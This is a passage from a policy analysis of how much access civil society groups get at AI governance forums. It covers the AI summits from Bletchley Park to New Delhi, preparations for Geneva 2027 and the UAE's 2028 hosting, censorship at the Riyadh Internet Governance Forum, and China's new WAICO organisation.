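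The main argument for staying is that the convention includes most leading military powers. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties, and Russia used cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2022. They would probably also stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a separate treaty reply that it would still bind the countries that joined and make the weapons harder for other countries to justify. That effect would be smaller if arms producers such as France, Germany and South Korea also stayed out, and all three have recently argued for a voluntary agreement.

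For NGOs, a separate process would at least remove Russia's power to close the meeting. The organising governments, probably friendly ones such as Austria or Mexico, would decide who could attend and speak. In the final negotiations on the mine ban, governments let the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attend and speak, but only states could vote.

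## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At an AI summit, the host government decides who attends, what they discuss and which sessions they may enter. Other states cannot formally veto an NGO's attendance, whereas Russia can in the Global Mechanism. The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

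The summit series has no permanent secretariat, no accreditation rules and no published procedure for choosing the next host. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves civil society always reacting to others' decisions. An organisation that had learned how to get a hearing from French officials had to start again with Indian ones. Switzerland's role as the 2027 host was confirmed only in New Delhi, which left little time to raise money for travel. No one formally checks whether governments have kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

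The host also leads the work on the summit's declaration. Unlike a party to the weapons convention, a government that dislikes the text can't stop the others from signing it. But it has some leverage, because a host that wants many signatures has a reason to soften the wording.

### Bletchley Park: a closed meeting

Matt Clifford, one of the summit's main planners, wanted about 100 guests because the venue was small and he hoped for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The final number was about 150.

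The list of confirmed guests in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 names under "academia and civil society". Most are universities, research institutes and think tanks. The heading also covers a British government research agency, a human rights commission of the African Union, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is part of the Chinese state. The list includes no trade union and no large human rights organisation such as Amnesty International or Privacy International.

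Both of those organisations signed an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak two days before the summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports more than 100 signatories. Three British organisations coordinated the letter: the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. They called the summit a "closed door event" and said it paid too much attention to remote risks from the most advanced systems and too little to present harms, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm". They wanted the communities most exposed to those harms to have an "equal seat at the table". According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, one signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers.

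Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, signed the letter and were also on the guest list. Their inclusion fits the letter's more careful claim, that civil society involvement was "selective and limited", better than the idea that the government had shut everyone out.

The UK government also held 24 events before the summit with partners such as the Royal Society, at which hundreds of people gave their views. These events let a wider group speak to British officials, but not to the other 27 governments attending the summit.

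On the first day of the Bletchley summit, guests from all sectors joined eight roundtables. On the second, Sunak met a group that the UK government had described in advance as "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while ministers held a parallel meeting to agree next steps. Some civil society representatives attended Sunak's meeting, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But governments had already agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The programme included no drafting session, so officials had presumably settled most of the text before the guests arrived.

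On the second day, governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing advanced AI models. This gave companies a formal share in one of the summit's results, while civil society had none. The governments had a practical reason to include companies, because they wanted them to submit their own models for testing.

According to the chair's summary, participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as future ones, which is close to the letter's demand. The letter probably had little influence on this, because the programme published two weeks earlier already included a roundtable on bias, election disruption and inequality. Campaigners may have helped to add that subject during the earlier consultations, but it was covered in only one of the eight roundtables.

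China signed the declaration, and its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the first day. It was less clear whether he took part on the second day. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the group photograph. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry later said he had attended. If the public could not tell whether China had attended, groups outside the meeting had little chance of finding out what it had said.

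The Bletchley text mentions human rights even though China signed it. The opening paragraph of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomes international efforts to "protect human rights and fundamental freedoms". The wording is mild because it praises what governments have already done without calling for anything new.

### Seoul: promises from companies

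South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. Guests from outside government were again "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme*. The main new element was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by companies that develop advanced AI.

Civil society groups and technical experts welcomed the extra attention to safety research but said corporate interests dominated the field. They asked for tests of how AI systems affect people in real settings, a larger role for workers and the public, and mandatory commitments from companies, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, but the commitments stayed voluntary.

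In the summit's texts, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in "conversations around AI governance". Ministers went further, saying they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the point at which an AI model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. This came closer to joint drafting than anything at Bletchley Park, but the ministers set no procedure for choosing the organisations or using their contributions.

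The wording of the Seoul texts changed when more governments signed. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The additional signatories included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda. The longer statement mentions human rights but neither democratic values nor the rule of law.

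Authoritarian governments may have wanted the democratic language removed from the ministers' text. But the ministers were writing about practical measures, and their officials may have seen no need to repeat the leaders' principles. Singapore, an electoral autocracy by V-Dem's classification, had signed the leaders' text with that language in it. China signed neither document, so it can't be the reason for the difference.

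### Paris: a steering committee and a wider agenda

France brought in more than 1,000 participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). It also involved people from outside government in the preparations, through a steering committee and working groups. Hickok and colleagues judge that the groups had "variable impact" and note that access to the main summit remained restricted.

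Access Now attended the French summit, and its *AI Action Summit* credits France with good intentions and welcomes some of the results. But it says the organisers invited few civil society groups, especially from outside rich countries, and gave technology companies more prominence. It describes civil society's role as "ad-hoc and limited".

The agenda had changed considerably since Bletchley Park. The future of work was now one of five work streams, alongside public service AI, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The declaration warned against market concentration and encouraged uses of AI that benefit workers. Unions and campaigners had raised both concerns in their letter to Sunak fifteen months earlier.

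This is the strongest evidence of civil society influence on the agenda of any summit in the series. But France had its own economic reasons to worry about a few American companies dominating the market, and employment is an obvious subject for any government discussing AI.

France also launched Current AI, a foundation meant to fund AI in the public interest. Access Now welcomed the foundation and asked it to support digital rights groups. Current AI's backers include governments and philanthropies, but also Google and Salesforce. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that much would depend on who sat on the foundation's board. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, hoped the summit's level of civil society participation would be "the floor and not the ceiling".

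China, the largest authoritarian government in the series, signed the declaration, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said it signed only what was in the national interest.

### New Delhi: open doors, with one exception

India was the first host to open the summit to the general public. It also offered civil society more ways to contribute beforehand than any previous host:

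- **Working groups:** the Indian government set these up before the summit and published their results on its IndiaAI website.
- **Expert engagement groups:** these gave the government a separate channel for specialist advice.
- **Accredited pre-events:** outside organisations ran their own meetings, which the government recognised as part of the preparations.

*Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickock, 2025) describes an official pre-summit workshop held in Geneva on 8 December 2025, where government representatives, UN officials and civil society speakers from the Global South discussed how the many AI governance efforts fit together. Participants noted that the summits lacked "shared expectations" about how to involve outsiders. The workshop itself illustrates this, because it was officially recognized but no set procedure turned its discussion into a proposal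 that governments had to consider.

In New Delhi, civil society groups held accredited sessions in the main programme and satellite events around it. Hickok and colleagues, of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, ran one of these, which brought together more than 400 people from civil society, universities, companies and governments.

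Alanoca and Okolo put the number of recorded participants in New Delhi at 600,000. That is thousands of times the figure for Bletchley Park, but the two numbers measure different things. Nearly everyone at Bletchley Park had a place at a roundtable with ministers or executives, and most of the people recorded in New Delhi can't have had anything similar. Hickok and colleagues write that the summits often resemble "trade shows". High attendance at that kind of event is little evidence of who influences governments.

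The summit was less open on 19 February, its fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society "was not permitted to attend" that day, although heads of state and senior executives were there. Alanoca and Okolo say, slightly more narrowly, that civil society was excluded from the main discussions. Security around heads of state is a plausible reason to limit numbers, but it doesn't explain why civil society was excluded while company executives could attend. The best-known image of the summit shows Modi holding hands with a line of mostly American technology executives, all men.

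Other decisions made participation harder without formally excluding anyone. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, praised the summit's openness but pointed out that its dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including China and the United States. It covers wider access to AI resources, national control over AI ("sovereignty"), and support for locally useful innovation. It also recognises multistakeholder cooperation. Hickok and colleagues say the declaration falls short on human rights and creates no mechanism for tracking what governments do about their voluntary commitments.

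### Looking for civil society's words in the declaration

None of the New Delhi declaration's main themes can be credited to civil society with much confidence. Of these themes, multistakeholder cooperation most obviously favours NGOs, but governments had already endorsed it in the 2023 and 2024 declarations. Wider access to AI was already among the Indian government's priorities, and ministers in Seoul had promised to make AI resources easier to obtain.

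Sovereignty is an even weaker candidate. Some campaigners want countries to depend less on foreign technology companies, but Hickok and colleagues observe that the White House and American AI companies also use the word to sell their products. A government could sign a statement about sovereignty while still planning to rent its AI from those foreign companies.

Hickok and three colleagues make a more modest claim, that the gradual opening of the summits helped bring equity and inclusion into the discussion. This is plausible, since researchers and NGOs from poorer countries had more chances to speak in New Delhi than at Bletchley Park, and some officials will have listened. But Hickok and colleagues don't name a clause that civil society secured. They worked on the summit for months and had every reason to mention a success, so the omission is some evidence that there was no such clause.

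Smaller-scale influence is harder to rule out. The summits have left no public series of drafts like the three that preceded the resolution on the AI Dialogue. An official in one of India's working groups could have copied a useful sentence from an NGO's submission, and only the people involved would know. In their accounts, participants don't say who wrote the first draft, but they agree that civil society had no place in the final negotiations. In *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit*, Partnership on AI asks for a seat "at the table where official outcomes" are written. The non-profit's members include large technology companies as well as NGOs, so this request did not come only from the industry's opponents.

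### More access, no share in the drafting

The organisers of the summits can show that each one after Seoul admitted more people, and in more ways, than the last.

| Summit | Recorded participants | How civil society took part | Who signed the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 | By invitation, mainly in first-day roundtables | 28 governments, including China and the United States |
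| Seoul, 2024 | No comparable figure | By invitation | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Steering committee, working groups and invitations | China signed; the United States and the United Kingdom refused |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 | Working groups, accredited sessions and public entry, except on the fourth day | More than 90 countries, including China and the United States |

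Critics accept most of this. Hickok and colleagues credit India with creating real space for civil society, and Linda Griffin of Mozilla praised France for "broadening the tent". But critics object to what the extra access was for. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly ask civil society to speak on panels but leave it out when they set the agenda and make decisions.

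Organisers can reasonably refuse to give NGOs a vote or a veto. A declaration that 90 governments will sign is hard enough to write without hundreds of organisations at the table, and nobody elected those organisations. But a host could still publish its drafts and respond to comments, and so could the AI Dialogue's new Co-Chairs.

Authoritarian governments are not the best explanation for the limits on civil society participation. The smallest and most closed summit had a democratic host. Seoul was hardly more open, although China signed nothing there, and in Paris the United States and the United Kingdom were the governments that refused to sign. No participant's account of the four summits reports that an authoritarian government demanded an NGO's exclusion, though such demands could have been private. The difference between the two Seoul texts suggests that a wider range of signatories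 can lead to a declaration without democratic language. But that would affect the wording, not who participates, and civil society had no part in drafting even the text with the narrower range of signatories.

Companies played a larger part. Executives sat with heads of government at Bletchley Park, made the main new commitments in Seoul and kept their access in New Delhi on the day civil society lost its own. Alanoca and Okolo argue that when critics are absent, executives' claims go unchallenged. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who answered a question about AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. But governments issued the invitations, and they gave companies a privileged place because they wanted investment, or cooperation on safety, that only companies could provide.

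Most of the variation in civil society access between summits therefore came from decisions by the British, French and Indian governments as hosts, while China and the big technology companies were involved in nearly all of the summits. India is the hardest host to distinguish from the authoritarian participants, because V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. Its record doesn't fit neatly with either a democratic or an authoritarian label, since the government admitted far more people than any democratic host had but excluded civil society from the most important day.

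Four quite different governments hosted the summits, but civil society never had a formal role in agreeing the declaration. The hosts' choices can't explain this consistency. The most likely reason is that governments of all kinds prefer to negotiate with each other in private, and the series has no rules requiring them to do otherwise.

### Preparations for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN. The summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but must not have undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

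Swiss officials involved civil society early in preparing the 2027 Geneva summit. They asked ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, to host the first workshop, in Zurich on 1 April 2026, with 40 participants from government, business, academia and civil society. Two ambassadors working on the summit helped run the workshop. The workshop was by invitation, but the organisers also took written submissions through an open call, and the report to the government drew on both, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

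On 6 May the Swiss communications office co-hosted an online workshop with civil society groups, described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). More than 65 people took part, in five regional groups. The format and date were still open, so participants could comment before the main decisions, which civil society had rarely been able to do at earlier summits. They had four main requests:

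- Human rights should be the basis for the summit's agenda and commitments.
- The organisers should pay for civil society travel and help with visas.
- Civil society should have a formal role in setting the agenda, and the organisers should explain how they used its suggestions.
- A public register should list each commitment, who is responsible for it and the deadline.

Swiss officials were sympathetic on several points, saying they wanted voices from the Global South to be heard and more continuity between summits. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" AI governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He also said Switzerland wanted "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils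 Agenda* reports. Such processes could eventually address the lack of rules, although the Swiss can't bind future hosts. The United Arab Emirates has said it will host in 2028, and Japan is interested in hosting a future summit.

Switzerland's firm promises are smaller. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (August 2026) sets out a series of "Road to Geneva" events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and organisations can propose their own events. The organisers approved, for example, a day-long conference near Lausanne on Swiss dependence on American and Chinese AI (C4DT, *AI Sovereignty*). This is much like India's system of accredited pre-events. The August plan gives civil society no part in drafting the declaration and does not mention a travel fund or a register of commitments.

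Human rights was the one request that every regional group made at the May workshop. Two months later, Switzerland announced two priorities that do not mention human rights, AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss government says that the framework leaves room for new developments, so the subject may still appear in the detailed programme.

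Cost will affect which civil society groups can take part in the Geneva summit. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and Alanoca and Okolo warn that visas and costs could keep out the people the summit most needs to hear. Holding it back-to-back with the UN's AI for Good conference will let some organisations attend both on one trip. But the second AI Dialogue takes place in New York only seven weeks earlier, and a small NGO that can afford one long journey will have to choose. The Co-Chairs in New York must at least take its contribution into account when governments negotiate, while Switzerland has not yet made a similar promise for Geneva.

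## Meetings hosted by authoritarian governments

In 2028 the United Arab Emirates will become the first closed autocracy to host an AI summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the choice of host in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He also called the UAE a "partner for the Geneva summit", according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026), so Emirati officials may have some influence on the preparations a year before they host.

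The two governments describe this partnership differently. Abu Dhabi's crown prince thanked Parmelin for Switzerland's "partnership interest", in the words of Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* (2026), which sounds like an arrangement still under discussion. Two days after Parmelin's announcement, the Emirati state news agency WAM reported in *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) that the UAE would "co-chair" the Geneva summit. But the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) names two Swiss ministries as the organisers and mentions the UAE only because Parmelin had met the crown prince. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in August, gives overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti and does not mention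 the UAE.

| | Swiss government | Emirati government |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE hosts in 2028 | Confirmed by the president | Confirmed through WAM |
| The UAE's role in Geneva | "Partner", with no duties specified | "Co-chair", with no duties specified |
| A say over Geneva's agenda or guest list | Not announced | Not announced |
| City, dates and entry rules for 2028 | Not announced | Not announced |

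"Partner" may refer only to a custom among summit hosts. The previous, current and next hosts work together in an informal "troika", according to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a June 2025 cabinet paper by two Swiss ministries, released under Switzerland's freedom of information law. Under that custom, the UAE would help prepare the Geneva summit without sharing control of it.

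The same paper warns that other countries, "particularly from the Gulf region", are trying to gain influence over digital governance by attracting international organisations to their cities. Eight months later, Switzerland named the UAE as its partner. A later paper in the same release shows that Switzerland was still waiting for India to officially agree to its bid, so the current host seems to have a large say in who hosts next. Civil society had no formal opportunity to comment on the choice of the UAE.

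WAM says the summit brings together government leaders, policymakers, technology pioneers, experts and representatives of international organisations. Its list omits civil society, which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications includes in the equivalent list for Geneva. A press report doesn't set admission rules, but civil society organisations that want to attend in 2028 have no Emirati promise of access to rely on.

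### What a host controls

A host government issues visas, chooses the venue and polices it. Its laws determine what people may say and whether they may protest. At an AI summit, it also approves the side events and usually makes the official recordings.

A host government can obstruct a critic without refusing her entry. Suppose a Kenyan researcher plans to present evidence that police in the host country misuse facial recognition. Her visa might arrive the day after the summit ends. If it arrives in time, the organisers might move her session to a distant room, or hold it as planned but never put the recording online. She would find it hard to prove that any of this was deliberate.

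A civil society delegate attending a meeting in the UAE would have to consider the criminal law, which punishes insults to the country's rulers and online posts that damage the state's reputation. She would also risk surveillance, since a host government has authority over the phone networks, hotels and cameras that visitors can't avoid. In 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender, with spyware. They thought the UAE government was probably responsible. Mansoor has been in prison since 2017.

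When the UN holds a conference away from its own offices, it normally signs a host country agreement with the local government. This legally binding contract covers costs and security and extends some of the UN's legal protections to attendees. The terms vary, but a typical agreement changes the host's powers as follows.

| | UN conference with a typical host agreement | Summit outside the UN with no such agreement |
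|---|---|---|
| Visas | The host must issue them promptly to accredited participants | The host decides under its ordinary rules |
| Security inside the venue | UN officers are in charge | The host's police are in charge |
| Speech | Participants have immunity for what they say as part of the conference | The host's criminal law applies |
| Protest | UN staff decide inside the venue; national law applies outside | National law applies everywhere |
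| Badges and official recordings | UN staff control them | The host controls them |
| Surveillance | Hard to detect or prevent | Hard to detect or prevent |

The AI summits take place outside the UN, so no such agreement automatically covers them. Government delegates may have diplomatic protection, but NGO researchers probably do not. The UAE could voluntarily offer similar guarantees in a published document that names the people covered. Neither government has announced such guarantees.

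Even a good agreement does not protect a visitor's relatives in the country or a local organisation that helped her collect evidence. It also transfers many of the host's powers to UN officials, who then have to decide how far to defend a speaker against the government hosting them.

### The Riyadh recording

The UN's Internet Governance Forum met in Riyadh in December 2024. On 18 December, Human Rights Watch and ALQST, a Saudi rights group based in London, ran a workshop there on the UN's new cybercrime treaty. The workshop became the subject of a dispute, although the forum's organisers had approved it in advance.

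ALQST's speaker, Lina al-Hathloul, took part online because she did not think it was safe to travel. Her family in Saudi Arabia was under a travel ban, and her sister Loujain had been in prison for her activism. Human Rights Watch put her name card in front of an empty chair. Joey Shea, the Human Rights Watch researcher moderating the session, began with a moment of silence for people detained over what they had written online. Al-Hathloul then described how Saudi Arabia uses its cybercrime and counterterrorism laws against peaceful critics.

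The forum's secretariat, made up of UN staff, posted a video and transcript of the session but soon deleted both. ALQST's *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) reported on 23 December that the content had been restored. But the version the secretariat published on 13 January 2025 lacked large parts of al-Hathloul's remarks, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025) describes. It also lacked the names from the moment of silence and her comments on why some groups had felt unable to come.

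Viewers saw a note in place of the missing passages, citing the rule in the forum's code of conduct that participants should discuss "issues rather than … particular actors" and avoid personal attacks. When Human Rights Watch asked for an explanation, the secretariat cited the same rule and called its decision "non-appealable".

The rule is a poor fit for a workshop about how governments apply their laws, because a speaker can hardly explain how a cybercrime law has affected people without naming the country that passed it. The secretariat also applied the rule unevenly. Middle East Eye reported that it left in the case studies from Latin America. This is the best evidence that the secretariat was protecting the host rather than enforcing a general standard.

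However, secretariat staff also confiscated fliers from Amnesty International's stand that highlighted an Angolan detained over TikTok comments as well as a Saudi women's rights activist. If staff objected to both cases, they may have been applying the ban on "particular actors" more broadly, but they may equally have taken the material about the Angolan only because it was on the same stand.

The Saudi government's role is harder to establish. UN officials told Shea that the host government had complained about a video Human Rights Watch posted on social media and had asked them to revoke her badge. They left the decision open while they consulted New York, and she kept the badge. In its written reply, the secretariat did not deny the request but said it does not take directions from host governments. ALQST says the secretariat confirmed pressure to remove the recording, without identifying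 who applied it. The Saudi request about the badge is therefore well supported, while Saudi responsibility for the edits is a reasonable inference.

The evidence is even weaker for a second incident. During an online session organised by Access Now, pornographic images appeared on the screen just after someone mentioned the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. ALQST holds the Saudi authorities responsible for failing to secure the event, but acknowledges that nobody has identified the culprits.

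The edits probably drew more attention to al-Hathloul's remarks than the original video would have. Middle East Eye's *Why did online footage of a 'historic' UN panel in Riyadh disappear?* covered the deletion, and Context's *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh* covered the edited version. But anyone who relies on the UN's record, including delegates preparing for a later meeting, won't see the Saudi cases.

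### Protest at the Dubai climate conference

The UAE hosted the UN climate conference, COP28, in late 2023. That August, the Emirati organisers and the UN climate secretariat promised that activists would have space "to assemble peacefully and make their voices heard". The promise mattered because Emirati law leaves almost no room for public protest.

The space was inside the "Blue Zone", the part of the site under UN control. Activists needed the secretariat's approval for each demonstration, and its rules limited where they could walk and what their signs could show. They were not supposed to single out countries, leaders or companies. Within those limits they held demonstrations that would have been almost unthinkable elsewhere in Dubai, including calls for a ceasefire in Gaza.

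On 9 December, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International demonstrated for Mansoor and for Alaa Abdel Fattah, a writer then in prison in Egypt. Shea, who was also in Dubai, told the Associated Press that UN officials had intervened about ten minutes before the start. The officials said they could not guarantee the protesters' security unless the signs were folded to hide the detainees' names, and the protesters complied.

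In both Riyadh and Dubai, UN officials allowed general criticism but removed the names of particular prisoners. Human Rights Watch treats the two conferences as part of one pattern. The officials may have been sincerely worried about safety in Dubai, but the protesters had come mainly to publicise a prisoner's name.

The UN agreement could protect foreign campaigners for two weeks, but it did not protect the Emirati activists who knew most about the country. On 7 December, during the conference, an Abu Dhabi court opened a mass trial of more than 80 people, many of them already in prison after an earlier mass trial. In July 2024 it sentenced 43 of the defendants to life in prison.

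### What the UN's count of reprisals leaves out

The UN Secretary-General publishes a yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The September 2023 report, the last before the Dubai conference, recorded threats or retaliation against 220 individuals and 25 organisations in 40 states, about a fifth of the UN's members.

These figures are a minimum because UN staff can include only cases that someone reports to them, and they must consider whether publishing a case would put the victim in more danger. In the totals, a threatening phone call also counts the same as a long prison sentence. Comparisons between countries are especially risky, because a government that frightens everyone into silence may appear less often than one whose critics still dare to complain.

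The same report contains some evidence of that fear. Victims or witnesses in two-thirds of the listed states asked the UN to keep their cases anonymous, up from one-third a year earlier. UN staff also noted that more people were deciding not to cooperate at all.

When people censor themselves without being threatened, the UN has no case to record. An Emirati researcher who studies police use of AI may decide not to register for the 2028 summit. A foreign NGO with an office in Dubai may replace its panel on surveillance with one on AI in schools, to protect its local staff. In both situations, the host can truthfully report that it turned nobody away.

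Al-Hathloul's empty chair was unusual because it made an absence visible. Organisers could roughly estimate other absences through an anonymous survey of organisations, including those that attended an earlier summit but did not apply for this one. They could ask organisations whether they had dropped a topic or speaker, and why. If far more groups reported doing so for the UAE than for Geneva, that would be reasonable evidence of self-censorship, though travel costs would also have to be ruled out as a cause.

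### Whether to attend

Groups that went to Riyadh could put their case to officials who might never read their reports. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement* criticised the choice of Saudi Arabia as host, expressed solidarity with Saudi human rights defenders, and recommended changes to how the UN selects hosts. The organisation still held a session there because it had long supported the forum. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also attended, which produced much of the public evidence of interference.

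Attending also helps the host, which can cite its critics' presence as proof of tolerance. Attendees also face unequal risks. A foreign researcher who loses her accreditation goes home, while a Saudi speaker's relatives may still be under a travel ban. Organisations that attend should therefore ask those most at risk whether they want the publicity.

Some groups set conditions. In October 2023 more than 70 organisations, including ALQST, asked Secretary-General António Guterres to move the forum out of Saudi Arabia, but it went ahead in Riyadh. In September 2024 more than 40 organisations called on the Saudi government to release everyone it had imprisoned for online speech. Access Now's *Joint statement* (2024) repeated the demand shortly before the forum and noted that the government had not met it.

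These appeals failed partly because the Saudi government could hold the well-attended international conference it wanted without the signatories. Conditions are more likely to work when they come from governments whose ministers the host wants to be seen with, and when those governments set them before accepting the invitation. A narrow condition, such as an unedited recording of every session, is also easier for a host to accept than the release of prisoners.

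The clearest example of a boycott is from January 2020, when Amnesty International, Transparency International and CIVICUS announced that they would stay out of the Civil 20, the civil society meeting of the G20 group of large economies, because Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency that year. The meeting went ahead without them, led by the King Khalid Foundation, a charity linked to the royal family. The boycott denied the Saudi government the presence of some respected organisations, but it also left more room for organisations that would not criticise the government.

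Saudi Arabia released Loujain al-Hathloul in February 2021, less than three months after the G20 summit. Campaigners had kept her case in the news throughout Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency, and a new US president who had promised to be tougher on the kingdom had just taken office. Because either could have influenced her release, it isn't possible to tell whether the boycott contributed.

Civil society groups that stay away from a forum can still speak publicly about it. Before the Riyadh forum, Access Now brought together Saudi activists and a Human Rights Watch official for a public discussion, *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2024*, where no UN secretariat could edit what they said. However, such an event mostly reaches people who already agree with the speakers, while a workshop inside the forum may reach a delegate who disagrees.

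For most international groups, attending under published conditions seems better than a complete boycott, provided they are prepared to leave if the host breaks those conditions and have some way to continue from outside. Local activists face much greater risks, and nobody should treat their absence as a lack of interest.

The best time to negotiate conditions for the 2028 summit in the UAE is before the Geneva summit, while Switzerland still has something to offer the UAE, its partner. In July 2026, Albert Rösti called for multistakeholder AI governance on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that Switzerland chaired that year. According to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, he also named arbitrary surveillance as one of the threats from AI and wanted the UN to set an example in its own practices. The coalition's governments could apply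 the same standard to the AI summits by asking the UAE for written guarantees on visas, speech and recordings before they agree to send ministers.

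## China's AI conference and cooperation organisation

China runs its own AI forums, so it can decide who takes part without waiting for a turn to host. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's annual World AI Conference opened there the next day.

### Where the new organisation stands

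China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization". Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, but before the ceremony no country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Campaigners therefore knew of the plan for a year but had no public list of governments to lobby.

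Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that Kazakhstan posted the agreement online for public comment. But comments closed on 15 July, the day before the signing. They might have affected whether Kazakhstan signed, but they were unlikely to change the wording that 28 other governments were about to accept.

The original signatories, listed in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 signatories. The 37 countries on these two lists do not include the United States, India or any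 EU member. V-Dem classifies most of the 37 as authoritarian, but Brazil and South Africa are democracies.

China was the first signatory to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's government has also accepted it. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date that both the agreement and Russia's own resolution took effect. If the agreement did take effect then, WAICO now exists in law, but if only the resolution did, WAICO may still need other countries to ratify.

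The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, explains that the Council decides in plenary sessions where at least two-thirds of member states must be present, which would be 26 if all 38 signatories join. Only governments will vote on these decisions.

The Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. NGOs are not on that list. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, which might give NGOs another way to participate. By comparison, NGOs can observe and speak in the autonomous weapons talks, although Russia has repeatedly tried to restrict them.

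China has not published the Council's rules of procedure, a list of working groups, or any way for an NGO to apply to attend, speak or submit a paper. The Council probably hasn't written these rules yet, since China's foreign ministry was still describing WAICO as under preparation on 9 November. Magliveras notes that the agreement also leaves the powers of the Council's Chairperson undefined. If the rules allow it, a sympathetic chair could consult NGOs informally, as Robert in den Bosch did in the weapons talks.

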